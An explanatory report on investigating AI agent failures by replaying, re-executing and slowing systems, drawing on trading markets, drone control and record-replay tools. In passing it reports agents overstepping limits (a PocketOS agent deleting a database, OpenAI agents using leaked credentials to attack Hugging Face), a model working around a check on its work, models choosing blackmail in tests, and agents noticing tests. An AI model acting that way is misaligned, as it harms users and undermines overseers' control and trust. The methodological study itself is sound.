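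On 23 March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange permanently replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the opposite change, from continuous trading to frequent auctions, would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent by removing races. Taiwan's switch seems a natural test of their reasoning, but its effects are hard to isolate because share prices around the world were swinging violently in the first weeks of the pandemic and the exchange introduced new order types on the same day. Comparing Taiwan with another market over the same weeks could remove the shocks that both shared, but it could not separate the effects of continuous trading from those of the new order types.

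Other exchanges have added or proposed deliberate delays. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. This delay is nearly 2,000 times shorter than the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds, so it gives no person time to intervene, but it can change who wins a race to trade.

In the London example, the buyer's message reaches the exchange a few microseconds before the seller's cancellation. If the exchange delays both messages by 350 microseconds, the buyer still gets the trade. If it delays only the buyer's message, the cancellation arrives first and there is no trade. IEX delays both sides, but it updates certain orders itself without the delay, which protects them from being filled at an outdated price.

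### AI trading agents

The newest market records described here date from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they offer little evidence about trading agents built on language models. More detailed data might not reveal such agents either. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp use nanosecond records from the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse to sort traders by reaction speed into those that rely on specially configured chips, other fast traders, and everyone else. An agent whose model takes seconds to answer would presumably fall into the slowest group, alongside people. If the model instead wrote a simple program and left it to trade, the records would not distinguish that program from other fast traders.

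A label on each order would settle whether it came from an automated trader. Braun and colleagues note that Xetra, Deutsche Börse's share-trading system, introduced such a label, but American markets had no equivalent at the time of their study.

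## Replaying a recorded failure

A slow replay preserves the original failure as it happened, but it cannot show what would have happened under different conditions. For example, it cannot show whether the PocketOS agent would have given up or looked for another token if Railway's system had refused the one it used, because the record contains only the reply that Railway actually sent. To find out, an evaluator has to restore the agent to the moment before its request, arrange for a refusal and let it run. The agent then chooses its actions again, so it might not try to delete anything even if nothing else has changed.

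Running the agent again in this way is a re-execution, although people often call it a replay. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of whether agents can recover from their mistakes, distinguishes re-execution from replay. The evaluators restore each agent to the moment just after an error, check the restored state against the record, and let the agent continue with a simulated user who answers its new messages. Replaying the finished run can still produce a different result, for example because a command depends on the network. The evaluators treat any outcome that depends on such a difference as unverified.

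### Making a program repeat itself exactly

The debugging tool rr was first developed at Mozilla to record a faulty program as it runs and replay that run precisely. As O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), a processor given the same instructions and data nearly always produces the same result. The tool therefore needs to save only what enters the program from outside and the few things inside it that vary by chance.

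| What can vary | How rr deals with it |
|---|---|
| Replies from the operating system, such as the contents of a file or a network message | Saves each reply and supplies it again during replay |
| The moment at which a signal interrupts the program | Marks the moment by counting certain instructions and saving the processor's working values |
| The order in which threads (parts of a program that can run at once) take their turns | Runs one thread at a time and records each switch |
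| Instructions with unpredictable results, such as reading the processor's time counter | Saves the result or prevents the program from using the instruction |
| Memory that other programs or devices can change | Turns off the common kinds of sharing, including direct access to the graphics processor |

During a replay, the program's own code runs again, but rr supplies the recorded replies instead of passing requests to the operating system. If someone had recorded the PocketOS agent's software this way, replaying it would not have deleted the database again, because the software would have prepared its deletion request but rr would have supplied Railway's original reply instead of sending the request. An engineer could pause the replay for an hour without affecting the result, because the program receives the recorded times.

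The same design prevents the engineer from answering "what if" questions. If the engineer replaces Railway's reply with a refusal, the software may next try to open a file that it never opened in the original run, and the record doesn't include that file's contents.

Recording also slows programs down. In O'Callahan's tests, four of the five workloads took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as usual. The fifth, which built software by running many short programs in parallel, took nearly eight times as long. Even without recording, restricting it to one processor core made it take more than three times as long.

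A slowdown of that size can produce the probe effect. Running one thread at a time also hides some faults completely. A recording could still capture a double booking if rr switched threads between the check and the booking, but it could not capture a fault that arises when changes to memory reach different processor cores in different orders.

*Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes saving less, mainly the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run. A developer could similarly save every model output and tool reply from an AI agent's run. Feeding these back would make the surrounding software repeat what it did, which helps if the fault is in that software. But the model would not be running, so the replay could not show whether it would make the same decision again.

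### A market that cannot react

The most common way to test a trading strategy is to run it against past market data, which cannot respond to the strategy's trades. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared this method with a simulated market in which other traders react. They used both to study how a single large order moves a share's price.

The researchers fed real orders from one morning into a simulated exchange and added an order for twice the quantity available at the best price. They ran this 100 times with a buy order and 100 times with a sell order. The price jumped because the added order used up real offers, then drifted back towards where it would have been without the order. All the later orders arrived just as they had on the original day, so none of them responded to the large trade.

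The simulated market contained 100 simple trading programs, which set their prices based partly on the shares they held. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference between the runs came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

Balch and colleagues do not claim that either method is clearly better. The lasting change fits some existing theories of large orders, but the researchers' trading programs were crude, and nobody knows how the real market would have moved. The two markets also differed in more than their ability to react, since one used real orders at their original times and the other used invented traders and arbitrary units of time. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from the reactions.

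The replay's weakness would affect any attempt to edit the record of an AI failure. An investigator might delete the message that gave OpenAI's agents the Hugging Face credentials, then replay the rest of the board to see whether the attack would still have happened. But later messages would still refer to the credentials, because other agents wrote them after reading the deleted message.

### Why AI agents seldom repeat themselves

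Re-execution lets the agents respond, but it requires an accurate copy of their situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, says that developers must keep at least the agent's message history and copies of its files. Tools that save an agent's progress often keep less. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save their own state but not the agent's working files. A restored agent could therefore have a message history that ends before it edited a file, while the disk already contains the edit.

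Outside services are harder to restore. A website may have changed since the failure, and a responsible investigator would not let a restored agent attack the real Hugging Face again. The post suggests having a language model simulate the services' replies. This avoids repeating the harm, but a simulated reply may differ from the real one in a way that matters. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

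Even with a perfect copy of the situation, a model may respond differently in a replay because it usually chooses its words partly at random. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

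In practice, the same prompt often doesn't produce the same output, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

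The differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A server running an AI model handles requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Changing the order can slightly change the result because of rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. The answer one user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

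Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary calculations, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, soon adopted the same fix.

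*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batch size, change a model's answers. In models that reason at length, small rounding differences near the start can grow into different lines of reasoning. An investigator might therefore need the original hardware as well as the model to repeat a failure exactly.

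An exact repetition would only confirm that the agent could fail this way, which the investigator already knew. The investigator has to leave the usual randomness in place and run the agent many times to learn how likely the failure was.

### Estimating how often a failure recurs

Suppose investigators restore an agent to the same saved point 20 times, and it fails in three of the runs. The observed rate is 15 per cent. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

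( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* at 0.15 and *n* at 20, the interval runs from about 5 to 36 per cent, so the failure could be rare or could happen in a third of runs. If the investigators found 30 failures in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to 11 to 21 per cent.

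Evaluators should leave the original failure out of the count, since they chose this agent because it failed. They should also be careful about calling a failure a fluke just because they can't reproduce it. With no failures in 20 runs, the interval for the failure rate still reaches 16 per cent, and a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs would be absent from a set of 20 more than a third of the time.

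Small samples also make it hard to test a new safeguard. If the agent fails in three of 20 runs without the safeguard and in none of 20 with it, the safeguard looks effective. But if the safeguard made no difference and three of the 40 runs were going to fail anyway, all three would by chance be in the group without it about 12 per cent of the time.

The rate also depends on where the runs start. At PocketOS, an agent restored just after it found the token would presumably delete the database more often than one restored before it began searching. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this by restoring an agent at a series of points in a failed run and measuring how often it completes its task from each.

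The researchers give the agent its recorded messages with nothing added and let it continue with fresh randomness. They also check that the restored environment gives the same responses as the original, ignoring details that are bound to differ, such as times and temporary file names. An agent near the end of its run may fail only because it has little of its allowance left, so they repeat some runs with the full allowance.

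When the agent no longer succeeds from some point in a run, the researchers run it from there up to 24 times to test whether it has passed a "point of no return". They require 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success is below 15 per cent, which by their formula takes at least 16 runs without a success. Investigators could use the same approach to find when a harmful action became likely. That moment might come before any sign an observer could have noticed, so the intervention window might start later.

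A failure that recurs when replayed from one saved point may still depend on something specific to that task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests this by giving the same agent related tasks in which it could make the same error. It labels the error "agent behavior" if it recurs in enough of the tasks and "task-specific" if it never recurs. The test starts with three related tasks, and an occasional error can easily fail to appear in any of them. An agent that tried each task once, with a 15 per cent chance of making the error each time, would avoid it in all three about 61 per cent of the time.

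Repeated runs can also help explain a failure if investigators change one condition at a time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which a check stopped the model Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because the software project contained old errors. The model could fix all the errors or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check 13 per cent of the time, and did so less often when the researchers left fewer errors to fix. This suggests that the model was avoiding the extra work, which would be hard to establish from a single transcript.

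The way investigators change a transcript also affects the result. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers replaced sentences in the written reasoning of models that sometimes chose blackmail or whistleblowing in test scenarios. Handwritten replacements barely changed how often the models chose these actions, and the models often ignored them or quickly returned to their earlier reasoning. Replacements that the model generated itself had a much larger effect, and replacing some sentences this way eliminated the behaviour. An investigator who edits a transcript by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the original sentence had no influence.

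### Access to the models

All of this requires access to the model. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

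Complete transcripts would be enough to replay a failure, but re-executing it also requires the environments. METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which no transcript can show. Staff can fill in details that the records omit, such as the model's settings or what was running on the same servers.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not run the main research model, so they could describe what its agents had done but not measure how often the agents would do it again. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and restricted access to it, so the company could presumably restore it for a later study.

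Such a study would be far larger than the example. An agent restored on its own would get no replies to its messages, so a faithful re-execution would have to include all 1,200 or so agents that used the board, along with isolated copies of the software store and Hugging Face's servers. Twenty runs would mean restoring about 24,000 agents.

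## When slowing a system preserves its behaviour

Evaluators can safely slow a replay, but slowing a running system can change its behaviour. If they slow some of its parts while others run at full speed, the failure may disappear or a new one may replace it.

### Stretching every delay equally

The two booking agents that illustrated the probe effect also show when slowing is harmless. Agent A checked at 0 milliseconds and booked the last car at 3. Agent B, whose customer arrived 2 milliseconds after A's, checked at 2 and booked the same car at 5. If everything takes ten times as long, B checks at 20 milliseconds and A books at 30, so B still checks before A has booked and the double booking still happens.

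Now suppose the evaluator slows only the arrival of customers. B checks at 20 milliseconds, finds that A booked the car at 3, and stops. If the evaluator slows only the agents, B checks at 2 milliseconds and A books at 30, so the double booking still happens. Double bookings also become more likely in general, because a customer can now cause one by arriving within 30 milliseconds of A's customer, rather than within 3.

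A double booking occurs when the gap between the customers, divided by the time A takes to get from checking to booking, is below 1. This ratio starts at 2/3 and stays there if both times stretch tenfold. Slowing only the customers tenfold raises it to 20/3, and slowing only the agents tenfold lowers it to 1/15.

The same reasoning covers much more complicated systems. Let *F* be the factor by which everything slows, so that an event at time *t* now happens at *Ft*. Multiplying every time by the same positive number cannot change their order. Suppose a system's rate of change depends on its present state and on its state *τ* seconds ago:

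d*x*/d*t* = *g*( *x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − *τ*) )

A slowed copy, *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*/*F*), passes through the same states later. Its equation is:

d*y*/d*t* = (1/*F*) *g*( *y*(*t*), *y*(*t* − *Fτ*) )

A system slowed by a factor of *F* follows the original rule with every rate divided by *F* and every delay multiplied by *F*. If the system involves chance, such as customers arriving at random, two runs may differ, but the probability of a failure in each run stays the same as long as the random intervals are also multiplied by *F*.

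### A correction that arrives too late

A simulated drone shows how unequal slowing can hide a failure. A program is meant to hold the drone at a set height, and *x* is the error, the number of metres by which the drone is too high. The program sets the vertical speed in proportion to the error, but its height readings are *τ* seconds old:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

With *k* at 10 per second, the drone descends at 10 metres a second when the readings show it 1 metre too high. Suppose *τ* is 0.2 seconds and the drone has been hovering 1 metre too high when the program takes control. It reaches the right height after 0.1 seconds, but the readings do not show this until 0.3 seconds, by which time it is 1.5 metres too low. It then climbs to about 2.1 metres too high. Each swing is about 38 per cent larger than the last.

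Only the product *kτ* decides whether the swings grow. To see this, measure time in units of the delay, with *s* = *t*/*τ*. The equation becomes:

d*x*/d*s* = −*kτ* *x*(*s* − 1)

The limit lies where the swings neither grow nor shrink, so that *x* = cos(*ωt*) for some *ω*. Putting this into the original equation gives:

*ω* sin(*ωt*) = *k* cos(*ωt* − *ωτ*)

The two sides match at every moment if *ωτ* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*, so the limit is *kτ* = π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. *Delay equations in biology*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, reaches the same limit and cites a theorem showing that the error dies away at every smaller positive value of *kτ*.

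*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) divides the stable range further. Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, an error that starts out constant shrinks without crossing zero. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the system swings back and forth, but the swings die away.

The evaluator now wants to slow the flight tenfold so that people can follow it. The result depends on what slows down.

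| What slows tenfold | *k* (per second) | *τ* (seconds) | *kτ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Swings that grow by about 38 per cent each time |
| The controller only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The error shrinks smoothly to zero |
| The readings only | 10 | 2 | 20 | The drone is 19 metres too low after 2 seconds, and the swings keep growing |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 | The original swings, ten times slower |

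An evaluator who slowed only the controller would wrongly conclude that the drone was safe. Slowing the controller by a factor of about 1.3 would be enough to cause this mistake, since *kτ* would fall below 1.57. Slowing only the readings can cause the opposite mistake. If the readings were originally 0.02 seconds old, *kτ* would be 0.2 and the drone would be stable, but slowing them tenfold would raise *kτ* to 2 and create a failure that the real system does not have.

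Matching the average delay isn't always enough to preserve a system's behaviour, because some controllers act on a blend of readings of different ages. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a loop is stable with a single delay, it is also stable with any blend that has the same average. But a loop that is stable with a blend can be unstable with the single delay. If the drone's program gives older readings exponentially less weight, with an average age of 0.2 seconds, the swings die away however large *k* is. An evaluator who replaced the blend with a single delay of 0.2 seconds would see the swings grow.

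### What keeps its own pace

An evaluator can slow a simulated drone and its readings together, but deployed agents depend on people and systems that the evaluator usually can't slow. The table uses invented figures to show what may happen when only the agents run ten times slower.

| What stays at full speed | Example | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| People | An approver takes 30 seconds to answer, during which the agents take 4 actions instead of 40 | Supervision seems more effective than it is |
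| Outside services | A service allows 60 requests a minute, and the agents now send 30 instead of 300 | Refusals disappear, along with whatever the agents would have done about them |
| Timeouts | A program repeats a request after 30 seconds without an answer, and a 5-second task now takes 50 | Duplicate actions appear that would not happen at full speed |
| Expiring credentials | An access token lasts an hour, and a 20-minute run now takes 200 minutes | The agent loses access partway through |
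| Physical processes | A car keeps moving at full speed while its software takes ten times as long to react | The car hits things it would have avoided |

An evaluator can't assume that a slowed test makes a system look safer, because some of these distortions can make it look more dangerous. A lost credential is especially hard to interpret. It might stop an agent before it does any harm, or it might start a failure like the one at PocketOS, which began with a credential problem.

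Under the intervention-window formula, slowing an agent tenfold lengthens a 5-second window to 50 seconds, while the observer's delays in noticing, deciding and acting stay the same. A slowed test can therefore show whether people recognise the failure when they have enough time, but not whether they would have enough time in real use.

Some of these problems have simple remedies. Evaluators can lengthen the timeouts and credential lifetimes in systems they control. They can replace an approver with a program that gives recorded answers after 300 seconds instead of 30. They can also replace an outside service with a simulated one that takes ten times as long to reply. But, as in a re-execution, these substitute replies may differ from the real ones.

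Physical processes are harder to slow down faithfully, because slowing time changes different quantities by different amounts. The Uber car in Tempe needed about 22 metres to stop from 44.8 miles an hour. If testers drove it at a tenth of that speed, the same brakes would stop it in about 22 centimetres. A true tenfold slowdown would keep the stopping distance at 22 metres, but it divides the braking force by 100, because the car loses a tenth of the speed over ten times as long. Testers can reduce the force this way in a simulator, but hardly on a road.

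### Changing the clock inside a virtual machine

Engineers can slow most of a computer system at once through time dilation, which makes time inside the system run slower or faster than real time by a known factor. Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, developed it to test software on networks faster than any that existed. They ran the software in a virtual machine (an imitation computer inside a real one) controlled by a program called a hypervisor.

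With a factor of 10, the virtual machine's clock advances by one second for every ten real seconds. A network that delivers 1 gigabit a second therefore seems to deliver 10. To keep the software from detecting real time, the researchers had to change four things:

- The hypervisor divides the date and the time since start-up by the factor before passing them on.
- It sends a tenth as many of the regular ticks that operating systems use to keep time.
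- The operating system divides its readings of the processor's cycle counter by the factor.
- When a program sets an alarm for one second ahead, the operating system sets it for ten real seconds.

The core changes took fewer than 200 lines of code. Users choose the dilation factor with a single setting when they create the virtual machine, according to *time dilation*, UC San Diego's web page for the project.

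Slowing only the clock by a factor of 10 would be another case of unequal slowing, because the processor and network would seem ten times faster. A message that takes 10 milliseconds to travel to another machine and back would seem to take 1, and the rules computers use for sending data depend on that time. The researchers therefore slowed the network by the same factor, cutting its capacity from 100 to 10 megabits a second and raising its delay from 10 to 100 milliseconds. They could also restrict the virtual machine to a tenth of the processor's time.

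Data transfers then behaved almost identically. The average gap between packets, measured by the virtual machine's clock, was 0.458 milliseconds with no slowdown, 0.451 with a factor of 10 and 0.448 with a factor of 100. The match was looser when the network lost 1 per cent of packets, with gaps of 0.912, 1.002 and 0.896 milliseconds.

The researchers also used old computers to predict the performance of a newer one. The newer machine, running at normal speed, averaged 9.39 megabits a second on each of 50 connections. A much older machine, held to a tenth of its processing power and slowed by a factor of 50, averaged 9.25. These results are good for ordinary data transfers but are weaker evidence about rare failures, because two systems can have the same average speed while one makes double bookings more often.

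The slowdown did not cover the disk, whose moving parts would need a separate simulation, or the software built into the network card. The hypervisor and the virtual machine that manages the real devices also ran at full speed, as did any undilated computer at the other end of a connection. Programs could still read the processor's cycle counter directly, although newer processors offered a way to prevent this.

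Gupta and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. If *R* is the part of a delay that stretches correctly and *δ* is the part that does not, the virtual machine measures the total as too short by this fraction:

(1 − 1/*F*) × *δ* / (*R* + *δ*)

Suppose *δ* is 0.1 milliseconds and *F* is 10. On a connection where *R* is 10 milliseconds, the error is 0.9 per cent. But if two agents share a machine and *R* is 0.1 milliseconds, the error is 45 per cent. An error that large could easily change which agent books the car. Time dilation is therefore least dependable for very short delays, where the fastest failures occur.

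When an evaluator slows an AI agent's software, the model's response time may be the largest delay that doesn't slow with it. The software often runs on one machine and sends requests to a model on another. If the software's clock runs ten times slower but the model still takes 5 seconds to reply, then by that clock the reply arrives in half a second. The evaluator would have to hold the reply until 50 seconds of real time had passed. The agent must also have no access to an outside clock, such as the date on a live website, or it might notice that the times disagree and suspect a test.

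Slowing a system also lengthens the test. The agents at OpenAI used their message board for about 125 hours, which would take about 52 days at a tenth of the speed.

### Time steps in reinforcement learning

Speed can also affect what a program learns. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, usually acting in steps of fixed length. In 2019, before today's language-model agents, two research groups studied the effects of changing the timing of these steps.

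*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) varied the length of the time step in simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum and walking. With a standard learning method, performance got worse on two tasks as the steps became shorter and more erratic on a third, although making more decisions per second should help, or at least do no harm.

The researchers trace this to the method, which estimates how much reward will follow from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. An action might make a difference of 1 point if it lasts a tenth of a second, but only about 0.01 if it lasts a thousandth of a second. If the estimates are typically wrong by 0.1, the program can rank the longer actions but not the shorter ones.

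Other settings are counted in steps rather than seconds, so their effect depends on how long a step lasts. A common setting makes a program look about 100 steps ahead, which is 10 seconds at ten steps a second but 1 second at a hundred. Tallec and colleagues corrected for this in their comparison, and the standard method still performed poorly. They then designed a method that also adjusts the learning rate and how the program estimates and explores its actions. It worked well across different step lengths on three of the five tasks. Results on the fourth were too noisy to interpret, and step length still seemed to matter on the fifth, which uses a running robot called Half-Cheetah.

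Training usually pauses the simulated world while a program chooses an action. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) instead let the world advance by one step during that time, which is mathematically the same as adding a one-step delay. Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method at the time, performed worse with the delay. A method they designed for the delay did better, and on four of six tasks it even outperformed Soft Actor-Critic without the delay. The harm from a delay therefore depends partly on whether the program's designers allowed for it.

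Later work connects these results to the rescaling argument. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, split the reward that an agent loses in a moving world into three parts. One comes from learning, one from the moments when the agent has no action ready, and one from acting on old information. In the worst case, the loss from old information grows in proportion to this quantity for each action:

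1 − *p*^*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps the world takes while the model computes, and *p* measures how predictable the world is. If *p* is 0.99 and the world takes 10 steps, the quantity is about 0.096. Slowing only the world tenfold reduces *n* to 1 and the quantity to 0.01, so the agent may seem far more capable than it is. Slowing the model tenfold as well restores the original value. In a fully predictable world, *p* is 1 and the loss is 0, since the agent can work out what will have happened by the time it acts.

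In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose how long to plan while games such as Pac-Man and Tetris kept running. In training, the game advanced one frame for each fixed amount of planning. The researchers then ran the game and the agent in real time on separate graphics processors, and report that the agents still performed well without retraining. This is encouraging evidence that a simulation can substitute for a real-time test if it keeps the right ratio of thinking time to game time. But the researchers had matched that ratio to their hardware, and the games had no approvers, expiring tokens or outside services.

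A language model does not normally keep learning while evaluators test it, so the results on training matter most when evaluators slow a system that is still learning. Acting on old information also worsens the performance of a model that has finished training. Evaluators can remove this problem entirely by using a paused clock, which stops the environment while the model computes.

### Running the same test at several speeds

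Evaluators rarely know everything that affects a failure, so they can't be sure they have slowed all of it. They can check by running the same test at several speeds, such as full speed, a third and a tenth, and comparing how often the failure occurs. Gupta did this kind of check for data transfers, using slowdown factors of 1, 10 and 100.

Evaluators should count failures per run, not per hour. If a system fails six times in a one-hour run, an exact copy running at a tenth of the speed fails six times in ten hours, and its lower hourly rate is not an improvement.

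Evaluators need to test the system at full speed as well as at slower speeds. In the drone example, slowing only the controller by factors of 2, 5 and 10 would give *kτ* values of 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The drone would be stable in all three tests, even though it is unstable at full speed. Evaluators don't have to watch the full-speed runs as they happen, because they can count the failures afterwards.

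Suppose an agent fails in 30 of 200 runs at full speed and 28 of 200 at a tenth of that speed. The rates are 15 and 14 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 2,450 runs at each speed, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

Close agreement between failure rates at different speeds suggests that the parts left at full speed have little effect on how often this failure occurs, so people can study it in slow motion. It doesn't show the same for other failures of the same agent or for speeds outside the tested range. The totals can also match because two distortions cancel out, for example if slowing the agents prevents ten double bookings but timeouts cause ten new ones. Evaluators should therefore also compare the kinds of failure and the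 order of events leading up to them.

If the agent instead failed in only 4 of the 200 slow runs, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The slow test would then be a poor guide to the risk at full speed, but the difference would show that the failure depends on timing. A failure rate that falls as the agents slow down suggests that they normally act on old information or compete with something faster, while a rate that rises suggests timeouts or expiring credentials.

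To find the cause, the evaluator can repeat the slow runs, slowing one more part of the system at a time. If delaying an outside service's replies brings the failure rate back to about 15 per cent, the delay in those replies contributes to the failure. Engineers can then try to shorten the delay or make the agent check for newer information before it acts.

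## Markets run at different speeds in the laboratory and in simulation

Researchers can run the same test at several speeds in a laboratory market by setting how often the trading programs act. In the experiments with people, only the programs' speed changed, so the results show what happens when an evaluator slows one part of a system and leaves the rest alone.

### People trading against programs

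In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff tested the claim by Johnson and colleagues that markets change abruptly once trading becomes too fast for people. On 21 March 2012, they ran 24 ten-minute markets in Bristol, each with six people and six programs, both split evenly between buyers and sellers. The people were 24 students in four groups, and each group traded in six markets. Every student received £25, and the two who made the most profit won iPads. One student's screen crashed during a market, so the researchers analysed the other 23 markets.

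Traders received a stream of orders from imaginary clients. A buy order set the highest price the trader could pay, and a sell order set the lowest price the trader could accept. The trader's profit was the difference between that limit and the actual price. Each person had a counterpart program that received the same orders at the same time.

Because the researchers chose all the limits, they could calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. They measured how far the trades strayed from it:

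*α* = (100 / *P*₀) × √( Σ(*p*ᵢ − *P*₀)² / *n* )

Here *P*₀ is the equilibrium price, *p*ᵢ is the price of each trade and *n* is the number of trades. If the equilibrium price is 200 and trades take place at 190 and 210, *α* is 5 per cent.

All the programs set prices by a method called Adaptive-Aggressive, which estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades and gives up some profit when necessary to improve the chance of trading. The researchers varied the sleep-wake cycle, the time a program waits between actions, from 0.1 to 10 seconds. If people and programs mixed freely, half of all trades would be between two people or between two programs.

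| Sleep-wake cycle | Markets analysed | Trades within the same group | Share of available profit that traders earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 98.4% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 98.4% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 98.1% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 98.3% |

Only the markets with the fastest programs differed clearly from 50 per cent. Prices converged equally well at every speed, and *α* fell from about 10 per cent in the first 72 seconds to about 1 per cent by the close.

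Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, point out that trading partners changed partly because slow programs leave their offers unchanged for longer, which gives people more time to accept them. The timing of the orders probably contributed too. Every four seconds, one person and one program received an order to buy, while another person and another program received a matching order to sell. Two fast programs could adjust their prices and agree on a trade before either person had finished typing, which left the two people to trade with each other.

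Johnson's hypothesis predicts an abrupt change near human reaction time, but Cartlidge and Cliff saw a gradual one. The largest step in the table, 6 percentage points, lies between 10 and 5 seconds, both far slower than human reactions. But the experiment was not a strong test of abruptness because it included no speeds between 0.1 and 1 second, where Johnson had placed the change.

The experiment also couldn't produce the sudden price swings that Johnson had counted, because each trader could only buy or only sell, and the researchers controlled the flow of orders and the price limits. Cartlidge and Cliff instead used trading within groups as a sign of a machine-only market. But people and programs can each trade mostly among themselves without any price swing, so the result supports only the first part of Johnson's argument.

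### How well the experiment controlled speed

The sleep-wake cycle controlled the programs' speed imperfectly because a program also woke when it received an order or learned of a trade. At the equilibrium price, there would be about 144 trades in ten minutes, or one every four seconds. If every trade woke every program, one with a 10-second cycle would often have acted well before its 10 seconds were up. The 5-second and 10-second programs also both recalculated their prices every 2.5 seconds. These two settings therefore differed less in practice than in nominal cycle length, yet the results changed most between them. Chance may account for some of the pattern.

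With only five or six markets at each speed, differences between speeds could easily be due to chance. The statistical tests also treat the markets as independent, although the same six people traded in six of them. Cartlidge and Cliff do not state how they divided the four speeds among the four groups of students. If each group traded at only one speed, a difference between groups could look like an effect of speed.

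The results also depended on the pattern of orders. In half the markets, the same sequence of orders repeated every 72 seconds, and in the other half the sequence was random. With the slowest programs, trading within groups was significantly less common in the random markets, so the 47.5 per cent figure is an average of two different results. The fastest programs earned significantly more than slower ones when orders repeated, but not when they were random. Cartlidge and Cliff think this advantage was probably a by-product of the artificial cycle.

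The traders were students, some from a course that covered automated trading and others from an investment society. Professionals might have learned to exploit patterns in how the fast programs traded, or might have stopped competing on speed and waited for better prices.

### A software fault at two speeds

Earlier experiments seemed to show that fast programs damage a market. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) describes seven markets from 2011, three with fast (0.1-second) programs and four with slow (10-second) ones. People earned 90.6 per cent of the profit available to them against fast programs and 96.3 per cent against slow ones. Prices also stayed further from equilibrium in the fast markets.

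A fault in these markets' programs made them accept the best offer available whenever the best buying and selling prices were within 15 per cent of each other, even if waiting would probably have brought a better one. The researchers discovered this only after running another 24 markets on 7 March 2012, in which people made 11.3 per cent more profit than the programs. In more than 60 per cent of trades, people had posted a price that favoured them and waited for a program to accept it. The researchers cut the threshold to 1 per cent and ran the experiment again two weeks later with new students. In their 2012 report, Cartlidge and Cliff advised readers to regard the earlier published conclusions "with extreme doubt".

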